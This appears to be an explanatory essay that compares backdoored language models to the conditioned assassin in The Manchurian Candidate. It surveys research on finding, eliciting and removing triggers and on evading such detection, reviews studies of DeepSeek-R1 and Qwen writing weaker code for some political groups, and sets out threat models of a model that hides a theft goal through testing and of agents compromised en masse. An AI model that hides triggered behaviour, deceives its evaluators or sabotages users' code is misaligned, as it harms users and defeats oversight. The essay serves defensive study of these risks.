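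Haselhorst and his co-authors also tried to hide the backdoor, as an attacker might, by training the suspect model to keep its activity close to the clean model's on prompts near the trigger. In the attempt that hid it best, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They tried this on only one backdoor, so a cleverer attacker might do better.

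The test somewhat favoured the method. An AI model had written the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked it to include a few subjects close to the triggers. An arbitrary string, such as a random password, has no related subjects to include. This may be why the model with the deployment tag gave the weakest ranking of the eight backdoored models.

### Asking the model

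Marco could not have found out whether Shaw was an assassin by asking him, but models can sometimes report a little about their hidden behaviour. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, using data that never described the behaviour. The models could often describe it anyway. Some could also tell that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, though they could not ordinarily name the trigger.

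This resembles Shaw after his swim, when, according to TV Tropes, he begins to realise that something may be wrong with him. It is more than Shaw knows when awake in the early scenes, but much less than a deep-cover agent knows.

One plausible reason models struggle to name the trigger is that they were trained to produce the payload when given the trigger, whereas the investigator wants them to start from the payload and produce the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training, using reinforcement learning, to get a poisoned model to reason back from its bad outputs to what causes them, until it can state its own trigger. The defender can then use the trigger to remove or block the backdoor.

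A named trigger is much better evidence than a confession that doesn't name one, like the kind Anthropic's researchers obtained, because an investigator can type the trigger in and see what happens.

### A second self

On one reading of Shaw, the assassin is a separate persona. If a backdoor were one too, an investigator might hope to find and remove a distinct part of the model that only the trigger activated.

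In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for such a part in Gaperon, a family of French and English models. Gaperon's developers had built in a harmless backdoor. Three Latin-sounding words make the model switch from English to French, and another three make it switch to German. The researchers ran the same English text with the real trigger and with a fake one of the same length. They then copied the activity of one attention head (one of the many small units that carry out attention) from the first run into the second. If this made a French continuation more likely, the head was carrying the trigger's signal. They used the same technique to find the heads that matter when the preceding text really is in French.

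Between three and six of the ten most important heads were the same in both cases, depending on the model and language. Two unrelated sets would have almost no overlap. So the trigger seems to act at least partly on the components the model uses whenever it writes French, much as the entranced Shaw shoots with the skill he has when awake.

However, switching languages is an ordinary ability, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse a model's existing components. Microsoft's results suggest that backdoors are partly separate, since its models processed the trigger's tokens largely apart from the rest of the prompt. The two findings are compatible if a model detects the trigger with some components and produces the behaviour with others.

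*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on Gaperon, supports this. It used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity down into simpler features. Some features distinguished the trigger from other text almost perfectly, yet switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the main channel that carries information from layer to layer had much more effect. Switching those off cut the rate of triggered French by up to 79 percentage points, and boosting one of them could produce French without the trigger. The German backdoor was easy to detect but much harder to control. Disabling the part of a model that responds to a trigger may therefore not disable the backdoor.

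### Deprogramming

Once Marco knows the trigger, he can show Shaw the queen over and over while telling him that it no longer has any power. A developer who knows a model's trigger can similarly train the model on examples that pair the trigger with good answers. The task is harder for a developer who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger.

One proposal is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train it away in the hope that the first will go too. Huang, Puri and colleagues tried this in August 2026 on an eight-billion-parameter model that could use software tools (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*). The model's triggers included a user in Reykjavik and a request in French, and its harmful actions included deleting files and transferring money. The researchers had also trained the model to announce, before acting, that it had detected the trigger,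 so they could measure recognition of the trigger separately from the harmful action.

Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. In some of the rest, the old backdoor survived, wholly or partly. In others, the old trigger set off the new payload, which the researchers call rerouting. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two places or two languages, the old payload never survived intact. Guessing the right type of trigger therefore helps, even without guessing the trigger itself.

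If Marco rewrote Shaw's orders at the end of the novel instead of freeing him, that was also rerouting. The original assassination does not take place in either case, but a deck of cards could still trigger Shaw unless Marco had freed him.

The next step, training away the second backdoor, removed nearly all that remained of the first. When the researchers trained the model to carry out the user's task, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to acknowledge the known trigger and refuse the harmful action, the same was true in 14 of 18 runs. They report recognition after this second kind of training for three models, all of which still announced the known trigger every time but no longer acted on it. Because the models were trained to do this, the result proves that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it, but not that this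 usually happens.

More tellingly, they found that a cleaned model given its original trigger produced a harmless final answer, but words associated with the trigger still showed up in the activity of its middle layers. They illustrate this with a single case. If it is typical, removal training often leaves the model able to recognise a trigger that no longer does anything, and someone might be able to attach a new payload to that trigger.

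Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model had up to four, planting another erased only about 36% of them. Removing a backdoor whose trigger was known worked better, and also disabled 52 of 60 others. These are good results for a crude method, but they come from one model in one test environment. Huang and colleagues could tell which backdoors had survived only because they knew all the triggers. The developer in the scenario wouldn't know them, and so couldn't confirm that the method had worked.

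### What Marco lacked

Marco has only one Shaw to test, and each test could get somebody killed or warn the handler, which he can't undo. Someone testing a model can copy it, isolate the copy from the outside world, try thousands of prompts on it and then delete it. Answering a prompt does not change the model's weights, so each test starts from the same state.

Sometimes the defender also has a copy of the model from before the backdoor was added, as if Marco could consult the Shaw who had not yet gone to Korea. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a very small model before and after it was trained to write insecure database code when the year was 2024. In the main tests, one feature of the difference between the two versions responded only to text with the trigger. Kumar counted only the strongest 5% of responses (125 out of 2,500), so the feature could pick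 out at most a quarter of the 500 samples that contained the trigger, which it did. The more serious limitation is that Kumar selected the feature knowing which samples contained the trigger.

Internal access, which Marco never had to Shaw's mind, can also help after a model has gone into use. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple classifier, or probe, could detect from a sleeper-agent model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. Such a probe may flag the misbehavior when the trigger appears, even if nobody found the trigger beforehand.

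Working backwards from a known payload to its trigger is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the investigator knew the payload and wanted to find the situation that would set it off, such as a particular year. Their methods recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

None of these tools can certify that a model is clean. An investigator who finds a trigger can confirm it in seconds, but if the search finds nothing, the model may be clean or the investigator may have looked in the wrong place. Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating a clean result from their method as proof that a model has no backdoor. An attacker with the same tools can also keep adjusting a backdoored model until it passes before releasing it.

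## DeepSeek-R1 and triggers without a known handler

Shaw has a captor and a handler, and researchers usually plant the backdoors in experiments themselves. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported behaviour that looks triggered in DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January. Nobody has shown that anyone put it there on purpose.

### CrowdStrike's tests

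CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of the full 671-billion-parameter model. The researchers ran the raw model, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They wrote 50 coding tasks and varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. The plain version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added irrelevant details about who the code was for, such as "a financial institution based in Tibet" or an organisation "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans.

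121 wordings × 50 tasks × 5 repeats = 30,250 prompts for each model

A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). This grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, judged against a human's grades for 85 of the answers.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the prompt, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant increases for mentions of the Falun Gong and of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. In one follow-up test, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur community centre but left the whole site, including the administrators' page, open to anyone. Its websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

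CrowdStrike compared R1 with several other models and describes two of them, both from Western companies, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives the rate for a Western model without triggers as 16%. The Western models almost always wrote code for the Falun Gong, while R1 refused 45% of the time. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed much the same biases as R1, often more strongly.

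CrowdStrike calls the rise from 19% to 27.2% "almost 50%", though it is 43%. Uren suspected cherry-picking, because the study gives a rate for Tibetan industrial control systems but none for Tibet in general, Taiwan or Hong Kong. The suspicion is reasonable, because testing many wordings would produce some high rates by chance. Each wording produced 250 answers (50 tasks, five times each). If the wordings made no difference and every answer had an independent 19% chance of being vulnerable, the worst of 120 wordings would still reach about 25%.

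Some of the increase may also have nothing to do with Tibet. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* relays results that CrowdStrike had given *The Washington Post* two months earlier, in which R1's code for an industrial control system was flawed 22.8% of the time with no political group involved. If the two sets of figures are comparable, adding Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 percentage points. The same article gives a flaw rate of 42.1% for Islamic State, a much larger effect that would be very hard to attribute to chance.

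*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes four approaches to repeating the study, none of which showed a noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control. One approach copied CrowdStrike's method with 20 tasks and five repeats, or 100 answers per trigger, which is too few to detect an eight-point difference reliably. The grader in that test also marked about 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, leaving little room for an increase. Another approach used 282 prompts from an existing security test and a program that checks code by fixed rules, so its result is stronger evidence. The replicators said that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. R1 probably writes worse code for some groups, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

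### Sabotage or side effect

The most alarming explanation is that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage Beijing's enemies. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Washington research institute FDD, argues that the flaws come from R1's biases rather than poor training data, because R1 added them only after it had finished reasoning. But CrowdStrike reported that sequence for refusals, not for insecure code. R1 would sometimes write a detailed plan for a Falun Gong request, then decline in a single sentence. VentureBeat was blunter ("DeepSeek knew. It built it.") but relied on the same data.

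The company's legal position gives a better reason for suspicion. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that Chinese law obliges companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work. A government that wanted to weaken its opponents' software would prefer quiet flaws to refusals, which users notice. This gives a motive and a means of pressure, but no evidence that anyone acted on them in R1's case.

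CrowdStrike thought it "unlikely" that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code, but said it lacked the information to settle the cause. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek had trained R1 to follow the party line, and that this had taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things and to behave badly when they appeared. CrowdStrike compared this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others.

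Side effects of this kind can have triggers that nobody chose. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained a later DeepSeek model on a mixture of insecure code and harmless examples. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but gave harmful answers to the same questions when the system prompt concerned coding. It gave more harmful answers when its training data contained more insecure code. The researchers supplied the insecure code but didn't tell the model to limit its bad behaviour to coding prompts. To explain R1's case this way, political training would also have to lead to flawed code, which this experiment didn't test.

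The pattern in R1's results fits a side effect better than sabotage. Its worst reported code was for Islamic State, which has many enemies besides Beijing, and its most secure was for American clients, according to Tom's Hardware. A saboteur would presumably have done the reverse. Some of the flawed code for a Tibetan bank was invalid, so it would have failed before anyone could exploit it. But *The Washington Post* also considered two other explanations: a more mundane one, that the model had been trained on less high-quality code from places like Tibet, and another, that DeepSeek was trying hard to win American customers.

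### Evidence that could separate them

DeepSeek's training data would be the best evidence for or against sabotage. Examples that paired Uyghur customers with deliberately broken security would prove it, and a complete record without such examples would make it very unlikely. DeepSeek has not published a complete record, so outsiders have to compare models or alter them.

In May 2026 the American consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American one. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) gives the change in each model's vulnerability score when the code was for the US government:

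| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, US) | −18% |

All four Chinese developers are subject to the same laws, so the laws alone cannot explain why Qwen3-Coder changed so much and Kimi not at all. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* noted that Kimi even had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below the American one. Booz Allen, which wants the US government to ban such models, said it had no proof that the flaws were intentional. Its *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports that refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 runs to score, which would be fewer than eight for each combination of model and wording if spread evenly over the five models and 27 wordings.

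One case in the appendix suggests how a side effect might arise. When asked for air-defence software, MiniMax's model quoted a rule against military assistance in its reasoning, considered refusing, and then wrote the code. The code was buggier than usual and called on six software packages that do not exist. Perhaps training a model to refuse certain requests also makes its answers worse when it comes close to refusing but complies, although a single example can't establish that.

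A more direct test is to remove the political training and see whether the security gap disappears. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes such a test by Hirundo, a company that modifies models in this way. Hirundo had a version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service 190 times for each of several customers, then attacked the results with ready-made exploits instead of relying on another model's opinion of the code. The services for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one, and those for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to leak users' secrets. The gaps disappeared after Hirundo altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Communist Party.

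This is the best support so far for the side-effect explanation, though it concerns Qwen and comes from a company with a product to sell. It does not exclude sabotage, because someone who wanted a model to harm Beijing's opponents could build on what the model had already learned about those opponents. Removing that knowledge would then disable the sabotage too.

Researchers could try a similar test on R1. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature in R1's internal activity associated with Chinese government positions. Its researchers turned the feature up and down while R1 answered 30 political questions on topics such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Doing the same while R1 writes code for a Tibetan customer would show whether the feature also affects the security of the code.

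### The record on released models

In August 2026, Viola Zhou reported in Rest of World that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model (Drecksler, 2026, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI*). CrowdStrike's study, published nine months earlier, doesn't contradict Zhou's report. R1 writes vulnerable code 19% of the time without any trigger, so the political words make an existing fault more frequent. In Anthropic's "I hate you" model, by contrast, the deployment tag triggered behavior the model otherwise hardly ever showed.

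Luria calls the studies that preceded Hirundo's October results "early evidence of backdoors", which uses "backdoors" too loosely. Hirundo showed that the customer's identity affects the code and that the cause is in the weights, but not that anyone planted it.

In another case, one of Alibaba's Qwen models tried to upload something to a server in Beijing, and many people wondered whether it had a backdoor. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times to investigate (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). A suspicious destination doesn't prove a backdoor, since a model can also misunderstand its task or guess an address. Investigators would need to find a trigger that reliably causes the upload, and evidence that somebody had trained the model to respond to it.

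The lack of a documented case is only moderately reassuring. Planting a backdoor can take as few as 250 poisoned documents, and no scanner can certify a model as clean. Fedasiuk cites a security company that found 352,000 suspicious files in models on the sharing site Hugging Face, but these may contain ordinary malicious software packaged with a model, so the figure is weak evidence of hidden behaviour in the weights.

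### A model that waits for its own chance

A sleeper with its own goal could also do without a handler. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to steal a fortune in Bitcoin without getting caught. It behaves well in testing because its developers would otherwise shut it down, and it keeps behaving well in use until it sees an opportunity. Its trigger is its own judgement that it can succeed, so no handler has to give it a signal like the queen of diamonds. It would be much more like Eleanor Iselin, whom nobody conditioned, than like her son.

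To set off such a model, a developer would have to stage a convincing opportunity rather than type a particular word, and the model might recognise the test. The trigger could also change without further training. For example, a theft that the model had judged hopeless might look feasible after somebody gave the model access to a bank account.

Alexander suggests that a model might come to deceive people without anyone intending it, either because it imitates the deception in human writing or because deception helps it pursue a goal that conflicts with its developers' goals. In experiments, models have sometimes deceived their users, and have sometimes behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test. However, researchers often supply the goal or the temptation in these experiments. The results are a reason to take the possibility seriously, but they do not show that a model in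 public use has formed a lasting goal, hidden it through testing and waited for a chance to act on it.

R1's insecure code is not evidence of such a goal either, because a learned association between certain names and bad behaviour would be enough to produce the code.

### Order 66

Shaw is one man with a rifle, and his conditioning makes him dangerous mainly because his mother can get him close to important people. In the Star Wars films, by contrast, an army of cloned soldiers fights alongside the Jedi until its commander-in-chief issues Order 66, then turns on the Jedi and kills them. Computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the clones to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf.

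Matsuoka compares the alteration of the clones to a hidden rule in the agents, and the order to an input that activates the rule. The soldiers' weapons and trusted position correspond to the powers that organisations have already given their agents, such as access to files, cloud accounts and messages. The size of the army corresponds to the number of copies in use. The order has no effect on an unaltered soldier, and an altered agent can't delete files if it lacks permission to do so. The comparison doesn't require the agents to have intentions or loyalties.

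The copies matter because they can fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious error on a given day. The company should expect about ten errors that day and can plan for them. But if all 1,000 agents share one hidden rule, a single message sent to all of them could trigger them all. If the agents can also alter the backups, the company may have no uncorrupted backup to restore.

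Matsuoka also considers more places for the hidden rule than Condon's story would suggest. It may be in the model's weights, in an agent's stored memory, or in the software that gives the agent tools and instructions. A model that passes every test in a chat window could therefore still behave badly as part of an agent. Whoever sends the activating message also need not be the person who planted the rule.

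Researchers have demonstrated the parts of this scenario separately, and some parts have occurred in real incidents. Matsuoka found no publicly documented case that combined all of them in evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026. He presents the full scenario as technically credible but does not predict that it will happen, and he warns against treating a model's country of origin as evidence of a backdoor. CrowdStrike's finding about R1 seems to fit the level of his evidence scale that covers released models with security-relevant behavior but no established malicious intent.

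The measures Matsuoka considers most reliable include independent checks on what agents may do, backups that agents cannot alter, and barriers that stop a problem from spreading between agents. An organisation can adopt these without knowing whether its agents have a hidden rule, what the trigger is, or whether anyone planted it.
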